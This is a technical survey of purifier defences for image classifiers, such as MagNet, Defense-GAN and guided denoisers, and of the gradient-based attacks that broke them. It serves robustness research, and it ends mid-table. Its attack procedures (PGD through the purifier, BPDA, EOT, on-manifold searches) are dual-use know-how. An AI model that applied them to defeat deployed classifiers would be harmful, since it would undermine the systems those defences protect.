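# Autoencoder Purification of Classifier Inputs, and Attacks on the Purifier and Classifier Together

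## Classifiers, adversarial perturbations and autoencoders

Input purification is a defense against deliberate tampering with an image classifier's inputs. A second neural network, the purifier, rewrites each image before the classifier receives it, to try to remove whatever an attacker has added. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes the purifier as a generative model, one that produces data resembling its training examples. Engineers train the purifier separately from the classifier, so they can place it in front of a classifier that is already in use.

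*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how well language models break defences against adversarial examples, lists purification as one of three common approaches to defence. The other two are adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarially perturbed images, and detection, which rejects suspicious images. The paper also notes that later analysis has shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. The credibility of a claim that a defence works therefore depends heavily on how hard people have tried to break that defence.

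### Classifiers and their loss

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. The image is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, with one brightness value per pixel for a greyscale image and three (red, green and blue) for a colour image. Three datasets recur in this field: MNIST, which has 70,000 greyscale handwritten digits; CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour images in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels and therefore 3,072 numbers; and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

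Just before its output, the network computes one unbounded score per class. These scores are the logits, written Z(x). A function named softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

f(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

The predicted label is the class with the highest logit, which is also the class with the highest probability.

A loss measures how wrong a prediction is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class y. A probability of 0.9 for that class gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Engineers train the network by adjusting its weights to lower the average loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

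### Perturbations and budgets

An adversarial perturbation δ is a small change to an image x, chosen so that the classifier mislabels x + δ. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack is harder because it has to produce a particular one.

Two norms are standard here for measuring the size of the perturbation δ. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), is the largest norm the attacker may use. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary classifiers, lists the usual budgets as 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet.

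Computers store each colour value in a picture as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 brings it into the range from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets the attacker move every colour value up or down by at most 8 steps, so a value of 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108. The attacker may change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture at once.

An L2 budget limits the overall length of the perturbation rather than the change to each value. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker could change one value by half its full range, or move every value by about 2.3 steps. Moving all 3,072 values by 8 steps gives an L2 length of about 1.74, far over the limit. Each budget allows some perturbations that the other forbids, so a defence that holds under one norm may fail under the other. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) normalises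 L2 distance by the number of pixels, so its L2 budget of 0.005 is not comparable with the 0.5 above.

No norm captures what people notice in a picture, and real attackers need not keep their changes within a norm bound. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) accept that norm-bounded attacks are a poor match for real threats, but defend them as a minimum test, since a system that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones.

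### How an attacker searches for a perturbation

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the attack as an optimisation problem: find the δ within the budget that makes the loss as large as possible. Under an L-infinity budget, one PGD update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y) ) )

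Here xₜ is the attacker's current image, and L is the loss for the true label y. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss rises as each colour value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, so every value moves by the same small step α. The projection Π then returns any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted one, and keeps all values between 0 and 1. For example, on the equivalent 0–255 scale, if a colour value starts at 100, the budget is 8 and α is 2, four updates in the same direction bring the value to 108. A fifth would bring it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108.

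PGD can converge to a weak perturbation, so attackers rerun it from other random starting points within the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points for each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. But their networks had no purifier, and a purifier can cause gradient masking, in which the gradient is useless to an attacker although adversarial images still exist. PGD may then fail even if the system is not robust.

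The choice of loss matters too. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round: instead of fixing a budget, they looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen target class t. Their attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max( Z₋ₜ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

In this formula, x′ is the altered image, Zₜ is the target class's logit, Z₋ₜ is the highest logit among the other classes, and c sets the balance between staying close to the original image and fooling the classifier. The margin loss ℓ is 3 if the target's logit is 4 and the highest other logit is 7. It is zero when the two are equal and negative when the target leads. The constant κ sets how large a lead the attack aims for. With κ = 0, any lead is enough, while with κ = 5, the attack benefits from widening the lead until it reaches 5. An untargeted attack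 similarly tries to push the true class's logit below the highest of the others.

The margin loss uses logits because softmax flattens out when a classifier is confident, which makes the cross-entropy gradient very small. Carlini and Wagner measured an average cross-entropy gradient of about one millionth near the original image, compared with one half at the closest adversarial image, so no single value of c suits both places. In their MNIST tests with randomly chosen target classes, the average L2 change was 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the margin loss. Both attacks succeeded every time, so the difference doesn't appear in the success rate.

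### Autoencoders and denoisers

Most early purifiers were autoencoders. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input by way of an intermediate description. Its first half, the encoder, maps the image to a list of numbers, the code, and its second half, the decoder, maps the code back to an image. Bank, Koenigstein and Giryes (2020), in *Autoencoders*, write the training goal as choosing an encoder A and a decoder B that minimise the average of

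Δ( x, B(A(x)) )

over the training images. Δ is the reconstruction loss, usually based on the squared difference between input and output. For a single image, the distance between the input and what comes out is the reconstruction error.

An unrestricted autoencoder could copy its input, including any perturbation. The most common remedy is a bottleneck, a code much shorter than the image, which is meant to make the network keep what its training images have in common and drop the rest. A bottleneck does not guarantee this, however. Bank and colleagues point out that a large network can memorise its training set even with a code of a single number, by giving each image an index.

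A denoising autoencoder learns to reconstruct each clean training image from a corrupted copy, made for example by adding Gaussian noise or setting some of the image's values to zero. A purifier has a similar task, but the corruption in training is random, while an attacker chooses the perturbation carefully.

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder, in which the code is random. For each image the encoder outputs a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the network draws the code z from the bell curve they describe:

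z = μ(x) + σ(x) · ξ, with ξ drawn from a standard normal distribution

The training loss is the sum of a reconstruction loss and a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises the distribution of codes for differing from a standard normal. Because the code is random, the same picture yields a slightly different output on each run, and each run is called a replicate. The code z is computed from the image and a noise variable ξ, which contains all the randomness and which *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) requires to be independent of the input. For any given draw of ξ, the code is therefore a differentiable function of the image. This allows the network to be trained by gradient descent, but it also lets an attacker compute gradients through the sampling step, typically by averaging them over many draws (expectation over transformation, or EOT). Other autoencoders use vector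 quantisation, which replaces the code with the nearest entry in a finite learned list and leaves no useful derivative.

A diffusion denoiser adds a controlled amount of random noise to the image, then removes noise in many small steps with a network trained to do so. Nie and colleagues choose an amount that overwhelms the perturbation but leaves the subject of the picture recoverable.

### The purifier and classifier as one function

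The purifier g changes the classifier's input from x to g(x), so the whole system, called the defended pair, computes f(g(x)). Athalye and colleagues use the same notation and add the property g(x) ≈ x, which the system needs because a purifier that altered ordinary pictures much would spoil the classifier's accuracy on them. Mathematically, the pair is a classifier with more layers at the front, so an attacker can replace f(x) with f(g(x)) in the formulas above.

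Unlike a purifier, a detector accepts or rejects an image without changing it. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) combines the two. Its detectors reject an image if its reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, which is set so that few ordinary images are rejected. A "reformer", an autoencoder acting as purifier, then reconstructs the images that pass. If the defense has only a reformer, an attacker just needs an image that the classifier mislabels after reconstruction. With detectors added, the image must also pass their test.

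The scoring also differs. Meng and Chen count an adversarial image as handled correctly if the system either rejects it or labels it correctly. A purifier on its own cannot reject images, so its percentages are not directly comparable with theirs.

### What the attacker knows

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For purifiers, the attacker's knowledge causes the most confusion, partly because authors use the same terms with different meanings. The levels of knowledge below all assume that the attacker knows the classifier.

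| Level | What the attacker knows of the purifier | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | Not that it exists | Zero-knowledge; "blackbox" in *MagNet* |
| Grey-box | That it is there and how it works, but not its weights or gradients | Limited-knowledge |
| White-box | Everything except the random draws made at run time | Perfect-knowledge |

The names ending in "knowledge" come from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), a study of ten detection methods. The term "black-box" can mislead, because elsewhere it usually describes an attacker who cannot see inside the model but can send it images and see its outputs, which is much more than an oblivious attacker does.

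Most claims of robustness need to hold against a white-box attacker. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the adversary knows how the system works, because designs leak. A defender may keep a small secret that is easy to replace and that an attacker cannot extract by querying the system, such as fresh random numbers for each image. Carlini and colleagues regard resistance to an oblivious attacker as a bare minimum that gives no reason to expect resistance to other attackers.

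### Reading a robustness figure

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a system still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Without a budget, this figure is meaningless, because an attacker with no limit can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) makes the broader point that unconstrained adversaries can typically get past any defence.

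MagNet's measured accuracy can depend heavily on what the attacker knows. Meng and Chen reported 0% accuracy against a white-box attacker and 80% against a grey-box one, after they trained several autoencoders and picked among them at random. Later in 2017, in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner trained their own autoencoders to attack under the same grey-box conditions, and fooled the real system on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. MagNet had held against the original Carlini–Wagner attack when the attacker was oblivious, but *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) found it vulnerable to oblivious attackers who built perturbations around a different norm, L1, which adds up the absolute changes.

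The strength of the attack is the hardest of these conditions for outsiders to judge. An attack can miss perturbations that would cause a wrong label, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value. Certificates give a lower limit by proving that no perturbation within a stated size changes the prediction. To make measurements comparable, *RobustBench* (2020) ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Its CIFAR-10 leader in 2021 classified 92.23% of clean images correctly and 66.56% under the strongest known attack at 8/255.

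A fixed set of attacks tests some defences better than others. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overstated the robustness of diffusion purifiers, and one that found PGD combined with EOT more effective against them. *NADD* (2026), another diffusion purifier, reports robust accuracy on only 512 randomly selected images because adaptive attacks, which are designed around a particular defence, take so much computation. That sample size gives a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, enough to reverse the order of two closely ranked methods.

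Errors in the attack itself can be far larger. CLIPure purifies each image by running a small optimisation when the image arrives. The reported robust accuracies of its two versions were 91.1% and 88.0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The original evaluation had left out the part of the gradient that tracks how the purifier's adjustments shift when the attacker changes the image. *TARO* (2026) restored that part and repeated the test with the same attack suite and budget, and both accuracies fell to 0.0%.

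## How purifiers are built and why they were expected to work

The main purifier designs differ in their training data and in what their loss function penalises. Some designers train on clean images alone, so that the purifier does not depend on any particular attack, while others train on attacked images paired with their clean originals. Most argue that ordinary images lie near a thin surface in the space of all possible images, that an attack pushes an image off that surface, and that the purifier brings it back.

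### MagNet: one autoencoder drawn from several

Meng and Chen trained MagNet's reformer only on clean images, using the mean squared difference between each image and its reconstruction as the loss. They wanted the reformer to leave clean images almost unchanged and to move adversarial images towards clean ones. The loss measures only the first of these goals, since the training set contains no adversarial images. For CIFAR-10 they also added a little Gaussian noise to the training images, which makes the reformer a denoising autoencoder.

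To keep an attacker from predicting the purifier, Meng and Chen trained eight autoencoders together and drew one at random at run time. The joint loss was

Σᵢ MSE( x, aeᵢ(x) ) − α · Σᵢ MSE( aeᵢ(x), ā(x) )

Here MSE is the mean squared error, aeᵢ(x) is the output of autoencoder i, and ā(x) is the average of all eight outputs. The first sum falls when the autoencoders copy the image well. The second sum is subtracted, so the loss also falls when their outputs differ. The constant α, set to 0.2, controls how much accuracy the designers give up for variety.

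Meng and Chen tested this random draw on CIFAR-10 with the detectors removed, computing attacks against one autoencoder at a time. Accuracy was almost zero when the system used the attacked autoencoder and above 90% when it used another. A random draw gave about 81%, which the odds alone explain, since seven draws in eight pick a different autoencoder and seven eighths of 92.5% is 81%. The attacker never tried to fool all eight autoencoders at once, and Carlini and Wagner later broke MagNet under the same grey-box conditions.

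MagNet's reformer and detectors handled different attacks. When the attacker wanted the wrong class to score only slightly above the true class, the perturbation was small and the reformer usually removed it. As the attacker aimed for a wider margin, the reformer failed more often but the detectors caught more images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy against an oblivious attacker was lowest at intermediate margins but stayed above 80%.

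### The guided denoiser: matching logits instead of pixels

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, worked with ImageNet photographs and trained on attacked images. Their denoiser is a U-net, an autoencoder with extra connections that carry fine detail from the encoder straight to the decoder. It estimates the perturbation and subtracts it from the image. They first trained it with a pixel loss,

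L = ‖ x̂ − x ‖₁

where x is the clean image, x̂ is the denoised version of the attacked image, and the subscript 1 denotes the L1 norm. Denoising brought the pixels much closer to the original, yet it hardly helped the classifier. Under attacks with a budget of 4/255, accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 20.0%, and at 16/255 it fell slightly, from 14.4% to 13.8%.

Liao and colleagues traced the problem through the classifier layer by layer. The small perturbation that remained after denoising grew at each layer, and by the last layer it had nearly the same effect as the original attack. They call this error amplification. Their remedy was to compare the classifier's logits on the two images:

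L = ‖ Z(x̂) − Z(x) ‖₁

This loss penalises a leftover perturbation by how much it changes the classifier's output, even if the change in the pixels is small. It needs no class labels because the target is the classifier's logits for the clean image. With this loss, accuracy reached 75.2% at a perturbation size of 4/255 and 69.2% at 16/255, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 76.7% to 76.2%.

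The team made 210,000 attacked training images from 30,000 originals. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of the full budget in the direction of the gradient's sign, and versions of it that take up to eight smaller steps. A denoiser trained with one classifier also protected another. At a budget of 16/255, it gave a ResNet 71.7% accuracy, compared with 72.9% for a denoiser trained with that ResNet. A related version, which matched features from a layer just before the logits, placed first among 107 teams in a 2017 competition on adversarial defences.

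Liao and colleagues tested their guided denoiser on attacks that resembled the training attacks and were computed on the classifier alone. They call some of these attacks white-box but concede in a footnote that "oblivious" is the right word. A true white-box attack, which takes the denoiser into account, later broke the defense.

### PuVAE: one reconstruction per class

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2019), in *PuVAE*, used a conditional variational autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder both receive a class label along with the image or code. At run time the purifier does not know the true label, so it tries them all:

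1. For each class, the encoder maps the image to a random code, and the decoder turns that code into a candidate image belonging to that class.
2. The purifier measures the root mean squared distance between each candidate and the input.
3. The closest candidate goes to the classifier.

Training on clean images minimizes a weighted sum of three losses: the reconstruction loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of an ordinary variational autoencoder, and the cross-entropy loss of a separate classifier applied to the reconstruction. The cross-entropy term pushes each reconstruction to look like its class. When the reconstruction loss dominated the sum, the decoder produced strange images. When the divergence had a heavy weight, the decoder produced a typical member of each requested class, even if the input belonged to another.

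A purifier that chooses the closest candidate is itself classifying the image. If the perturbation moves the image closer to the candidate for a wrong class, the purifier outputs a convincing picture of that class, and even a perfect classifier will mislabel it. Hwang and colleagues tested only perturbations computed on the classifier, so their attacks were not designed to change which candidate the purifier chose.

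### Defense-GAN: searching for the nearest generated image

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, replaced the autoencoder with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN has a generator G, which turns a short random code z into an image, and a discriminator D, which scores how real an image looks. Training sets them against each other. In the Wasserstein version that the paper uses, the objective is

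min over G, max over D of: E[ D(x) ] − E[ D(G(z)) ]

where E denotes an average, over real training images x on the left and random codes z on the right. The discriminator learns to score real images above generated ones, and the generator learns to close the gap. All the training images are clean.

A GAN has no encoder, so the purifier has to search for a code. Given an input x, it looks for

z* = the z that minimises ‖ G(z) − x ‖²

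and hands G(z*) to the classifier. In the main tests the search took 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starting codes, and the purifier kept the best result. Because the output always comes from the generator, it can only be an image that the generator is able to produce.

Samangouei and colleagues found that more search steps improved accuracy on clean images, but that under an FGSM attack accuracy declined after a certain point because the generated image began to reproduce the perturbation.

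They also tested white-box attackers, who computed gradients back through every step of the search, and accuracy on MNIST barely changed. Athalye and colleagues took this as a sign that the attack was failing. The Carlini–Wagner attack had no limit on the size of the perturbation, yet it fooled the strongest model less than 5% of the time and the weakest only 30%. An unlimited attack should always succeed, so the gradients through the search were probably useless.

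### What the first evaluations measured

The table gives a result from each original paper. Where a paper tested several classifiers, the figures are for the first.

| Purifier | Data and attack | Accuracy without purifier | Accuracy with purifier | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | MNIST, Carlini–Wagner L2 | 0.0% | 99.5%, counting rejections | Oblivious |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner L2 | 0.0% | 93.7%, counting rejections | Oblivious |
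| Guided denoiser | ImageNet, FGSM and a four-step version, 16/255 | 14.4% | 69.2% | Oblivious |
| PuVAE | MNIST, Carlini–Wagner L2 | 0.4% | 90.8% | Oblivious |
| PuVAE | CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner L2 | 9.9% | 36.4% | Oblivious |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, Carlini–Wagner L2 | 14.1% | 98.9% | White-box, with faulty gradients |

Except for Defense-GAN's, these figures measure how well a purifier removes perturbations that were not designed to withstand it. Meng and Chen wrote that they could not rule out weak attacks as the reason for their good results.

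### Autoencoder purifiers since 2025

Researchers still propose autoencoder purifiers, partly because they run much faster than diffusion denoisers. *Purifying Adversarial Examples Using an Autoencoder* (van Weezel, van Ree and colleagues, 2025) places a plain autoencoder in front of the classifier. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) uses a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden patches of an image. Training combines one loss for removing the perturbation with another for preserving the image's content.

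Matsumura, Tarutani and Miyaji (2026), in *Adversarial Defense Using Latent Anomaly Detection and Image Purification*, tested their design against attackers with different knowledge. Their variational autoencoder compresses each CIFAR-10 image to a code of 128 numbers. Besides the usual two losses, training penalises the squared distance between a code and a fixed centre for the image's class:

L = reconstruction loss + γ · divergence + α · ‖ z − c ‖²

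where z is the code, c is the centre for the true class, and γ and α are weights. At run time a detector flags an image if its code lies far from every centre or its reconstruction error is large. The team trained the classifier on reconstructed images, so that it would be used to the purifier's output.

The attack used 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. When the attacker knew only the classifier, 68.26% of the attacked images passed the detector and received the correct label. This share fell to 0.18% in the white-box attack, where the attacker also computed gradients through the autoencoder. The detector still flagged 30.10% of the white-box images, but it also flagged 9.19% of clean ones. Defense-VAE, an older purifier, dropped from 65.92% to 0.71% in the same comparison. The paper calls the weaker attacker grey-box, but this report calls it oblivious because it is unaware of the purifier.

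*PurSAMERE* (2026), a purifier that minimises an expected reconstruction error, was also tested against two attackers. One ran 20 steps of PGD on the classifier alone. The other knew everything about the system, including the seed of its random number generator, which the evaluators fixed so that the purifier always gave the same output for the same input. This attacker used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real purifier forwards but substitutes a smooth stand-in when computing gradients. Fixing the seed helps the attacker, who no longer has to allow for unknown random draws, but the result still depends on how well the stand-in's gradients match the purifier's behaviour.

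### The manifold argument

A manifold is a surface that can have any number of dimensions. A sheet of paper curled up in a room is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional space: two numbers are enough to locate a point on the sheet, although a point in the room needs three. Similarly, an MNIST image consists of 784 numbers, but most settings of those numbers look like static, and a much shorter list might describe the digits people actually write. The argument for purification has four premises:

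1. Natural images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all images.
2. Adversarial images lie off this surface.
3. The purifier returns them to it, close to where they started.
4. The classifier labels images on the surface correctly.

If all four hold, the classifier labels the purified image correctly. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of purifiers based on image compression, still uses this reasoning when it describes the aim as projecting adversarial images back onto the manifold of natural images.

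The argument works well for random noise because most of a random perturbation points away from the surface. Near any point the surface is roughly flat, so a perturbation splits into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. Moving to the nearest point on the surface removes the perpendicular part and keeps the other. If the surface has k dimensions in a space of n, a random perturbation has on average only k/n of its squared length along the surface. For a 128-dimensional surface among CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each, that is about 4%. However, an attacker who knows the surface can choose a perturbation that lies entirely along it.

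### How well the learned surface fits natural images

Meng and Chen write that researchers speculate that natural images lie near a low-dimensional surface. Defense-GAN has some theoretical support. If the generator and discriminator have enough capacity and training converges, the average distance from a real image to the nearest generated one shrinks to zero. But a purifier uses the surface its own network has learned, which can fit real images badly even if an ideal surface exists.

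Autoencoders fit handwritten digits well and photographs much less well. In Matsumura and colleagues' tests on clean CIFAR-10 images, an undefended classifier was 94.40% accurate and the full system was 79.47% accurate, even though they had trained the system's classifier on reconstructions. On ImageNet, Liao and colleagues found that an autoencoder with a bottleneck reduced accuracy on clean images from 76.7% to 58.3%. Under attacks of size 4/255, accuracy was 51.4% with this autoencoder and 20.0% with a U-net trained on the same pixel loss. The bottleneck removed more of the attack, but it also removed detail that the classifier needed.

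### Whether adversarial images leave the surface

Meng and Chen place adversarial images off the surface partly by definition, because they count an image as adversarial only if the classifier gets it wrong and the image does not occur naturally. This definition sensibly excludes ordinary test errors, but it does not imply that an attacker's images will be far from the surface an autoencoder has learned.

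A perturbation of length ε can move an image that starts on the learned surface at most ε away from it. Real images already lie some distance from the surface, so a small attack may leave an image no farther out than many clean ones. Samangouei and colleagues saw this when they used the distance to the nearest generated image to detect attacks. Their detector could not catch very small perturbations without also rejecting many clean images.

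Athalye and colleagues found the clearest counterexample in 2018. They searched for adversarial images directly on the surface that Defense-GAN's generator defines. Instead of changing pixels, they changed the code z to minimise

‖ G(z) − x ‖² + c · ℓ( G(z) )

where x is a real MNIST image, and ℓ and c play the same roles as in the Carlini–Wagner attack. Every candidate is an output of the generator, so every candidate lies exactly on the surface. The search began at the code whose image was nearest to x and ran for 50,000 steps, which took less than a minute per image. Its gradients pass through the generator only once, so the long purification loop causes no trouble.

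This search succeeded on every image. The average change was 0.0027 in the paper's per-pixel measure (about 2.1 in L2 norm), compared with 0.0019 (about 1.45) for attacks on the undefended classifier. Confining the attacker to the surface increased the average change needed by almost half, but did not eliminate adversarial images. A perfect projection would leave these images unchanged because they already lie on the surface.

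A generator can produce unnatural images, so a point on its surface may still lie off the true surface of natural images. This doesn't help Defense-GAN, which can only project onto the generator's surface.

### What purifiers do to attacked images

Purifiers often fail to restore the original image. Liao and colleagues compared the change their denoisers made with the perturbation the attacker had added. The denoiser trained to match the original image's pixels removed only part of the perturbation. The one trained to match the classifier's logits on the original image gave much better accuracy, even though it overcorrected and its corrections were so noisy that the denoised images were farther from the originals, pixel by pixel, than the attacked images were.

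Liao and colleagues concluded that their purifier works by removing some of the adversarial perturbation and by adding a perturbation of its own that pushes the classifier towards the right answer. The second effect has little to do with returning an image to the set of natural images. It also depends on the purifier responding correctly to each attack, and an attacker who can compute gradients through the purifier can search for inputs that make it respond incorrectly.

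Defense-GAN returns a generated image, but usually not the one nearest the input. Its search is non-convex, so gradient descent can stop at a code that is not the best available, and the result varies with the starting point. This flaw protected the real system when Athalye and colleagues gave it their on-surface adversarial images. The search settled on slightly different images, and the attack failed. An attack that keeps its change as small as possible tends to stop just past the classifier's decision boundary, so a slight shift can bring the image back to the correct side.

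They then attacked the imperfect search using BPDA, which ran the real search forwards but skipped it when computing gradients. The attack succeeded on only 45% of images, leaving accuracy at 55%, and changed each pixel by at most about 0.005. Defense-GAN could look like a partial success, but its protection came from errors in how it carried out its own principle.

### How the attack on Defense-GAN was completed

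Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, closed the gap in a 2019 revision of their paper. They kept the search over codes but looked for images that the classifier would still mislabel after a small shift. For a real image x with 784 pixels, they maximised over z the average of

margin loss of the classifier at G(z) + σ · τ / ‖τ‖, subject to ‖ G(z) − x ‖ / 784 ≤ 0.0051

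The vector τ is random noise rescaled to length σ, and the margin loss grows as a wrong class's score rises relative to the true class's. The attack used expectation over transformation, averaging over 100 draws of τ at every step. The noise simulates the errors in Defense-GAN's search, so the classifier will probably still be wrong if the purifier returns an image close to G(z) rather than G(z) itself.

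Accuracy fell to 3% under Athalye and colleagues' settings (20,000 search steps and 20 restarts) and to 5% under Defense-GAN's original settings (200 steps and 10 restarts). Jalal and colleagues tried several larger values of σ for each image under the original settings because the shorter search gives more variable results. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) therefore treats Defense-GAN as broken, and the 45% success rate is no longer a good measure of its robustness.

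These attacks allow large perturbations. A limit of 0.0051 per pixel over 784 pixels permits an L2 length of about 4.0, enough to turn 16 pixels from black to white. Jalal and colleagues used limits of 1.5 and 2.5 when they measured the robustness of their own MNIST classifiers. Defense-GAN may therefore keep more than 3% accuracy against smaller perturbations. But the average on-surface attack needed an L2 length of only about 2.1, so the surface offers no protection near the full limit.

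### Whether the classifier is right on the surface

Adversarial images on the surface are also evidence against the premise that the classifier labels the surface correctly. A classifier learns from a finite set of examples, and the surface contains many images between them. Jalal and colleagues searched these regions for two codes, z and z′, whose images look alike but receive different labels. They used the triangle inequality to set how far apart the two images could be. If two inputs differ by at most ε and the purifier moves each by at most η, the purified images differ by at most 2η + ε. Any pair of inputs that fools the system this way therefore corresponds to a pair of generated images within that distance.

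For a classifier that labelled photographs of faces by gender, 93% of the pairs found met the distance limit, and 57% of those received different labels. The differences between the images were tiny but often meaningful, such as a trace of facial hair or slightly wider eyes. Some pairs may therefore lie across a real boundary between the classes, where no label is clearly wrong. This objection is weaker for the MNIST attacks on Defense-GAN, which started from real test digits with known labels, although a change of length 4.0 can alter a digit noticeably.

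Changing the classifier can also reduce errors on the surface. Jalal and colleagues started with an MNIST classifier already made robust by Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, then alternated more of that training with updates on the pairs from their search. Without a purifier, the classifier's accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack with an L2 budget of 1.5 rose from 89.93% to 96.26%.

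## Attacking the purifier and classifier as one network

Defense-GAN was awkward to attack because its purifier runs a long search for every image. An autoencoder or a U-net denoiser instead turns one image into another in a single pass of differentiable operations, so an attacker who has its weights can compute gradients through the purifier and classifier together and run ordinary PGD.

### The gradient through the purifier

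Write u = g(x) for the purified image. By the chain rule, the gradient of the pair's loss with respect to the attacker's image x is

∇ₓ L( f(g(x)), y ) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤ L( f(u), y ), with u = g(x)

J(x), the Jacobian of the purifier, is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output value i changes as input value j rises. For a CIFAR-10 image the table has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, but the attacker never has to write it out. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, works backwards through the classifier's layers and then through the purifier's to give the gradient of the pair. PGD then runs as before, using this gradient.

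PGD's projection step keeps the attacker's image x within the perturbation budget, but it doesn't constrain the purified image g(x), which may move much farther.

An oblivious attacker instead follows ∇ₓ L(f(x), y). This gradient leaves out J and evaluates the classifier at x rather than at g(x), so it points towards a higher loss for the classifier alone, not for the purifier and classifier together.

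Athalye and colleagues note that gradients through the combined network are often enough to defeat a smooth purifier. If the purifier includes rounding or other steps that have no useful derivative, the attack needs an approximation in place of J, as in BPDA. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, found that attacks using exact gradients through long purification chains expose weaknesses that attacks using approximate gradients miss.

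### How the guided denoiser was broken

The guided denoiser, trained to preserve the classifier's logits, is a single differentiable network. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 2/255. They first repeated the original kind of evaluation, computing perturbations on the classifier alone and then passing the attacked images through the denoiser. The denoiser and classifier together kept 75% accuracy, close to the 76.2% that Liao and colleagues had reported on clean images.

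Uesato and colleagues then ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier as one network, with the margin loss, random starting points and at most 100 steps. Accuracy fell to 0%. The two tests used the same images, budget and denoiser weights, and differed only in the function that the attacker optimised.

Athalye and Carlini (2018) confirmed the break in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, using the code and trained weights that the denoiser's designers had released. Unmodified PGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy to 0% at a budget of 4/255, where Liao and colleagues had reported 75.2%. The attack also succeeded every time when the target labels were drawn at random from the ImageNet classes. Two teams got the same result with different losses and budgets, so an error in either implementation is an unlikely explanation.

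The denoiser's first place in the 2017 competition is consistent with these results, because the competing attackers had no access to the model and did not know which defence they faced. Uesato and colleagues accept that the denoiser was real progress against such attackers. Athalye and Carlini are more critical, noting that many earlier schemes already withstood oblivious attacks.

### Pairs that are weaker than the bare classifier

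The end-to-end attack predates 2018. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) ran it against one of the first autoencoder purifiers and found that the purifier made the system easier to attack.

They trained an autoencoder on MNIST to map attacked images back to the originals and to leave the originals unchanged. It corrected at least 90% of the errors that the attacks had caused, even when the attacks came from a classifier other than the one used in training. Gu and Rigazio then stacked the autoencoder and its classifier into one network and searched for new perturbations, minimising

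c · ‖r‖₂ + L( f(g(x + r)), t )

where r is the perturbation, t is the label the attacker wants, and c sets the balance between a small perturbation and a successful one. For each network they chose c so that the attack caused errors on at least 99% of images while keeping perturbations as small as possible. The table gives the average distortion, a measure based on the squared change per pixel.

| Classifier | Error on old attacks, with autoencoder | Distortion to fool bare classifier | Distortion to fool the pair |
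|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.049 |
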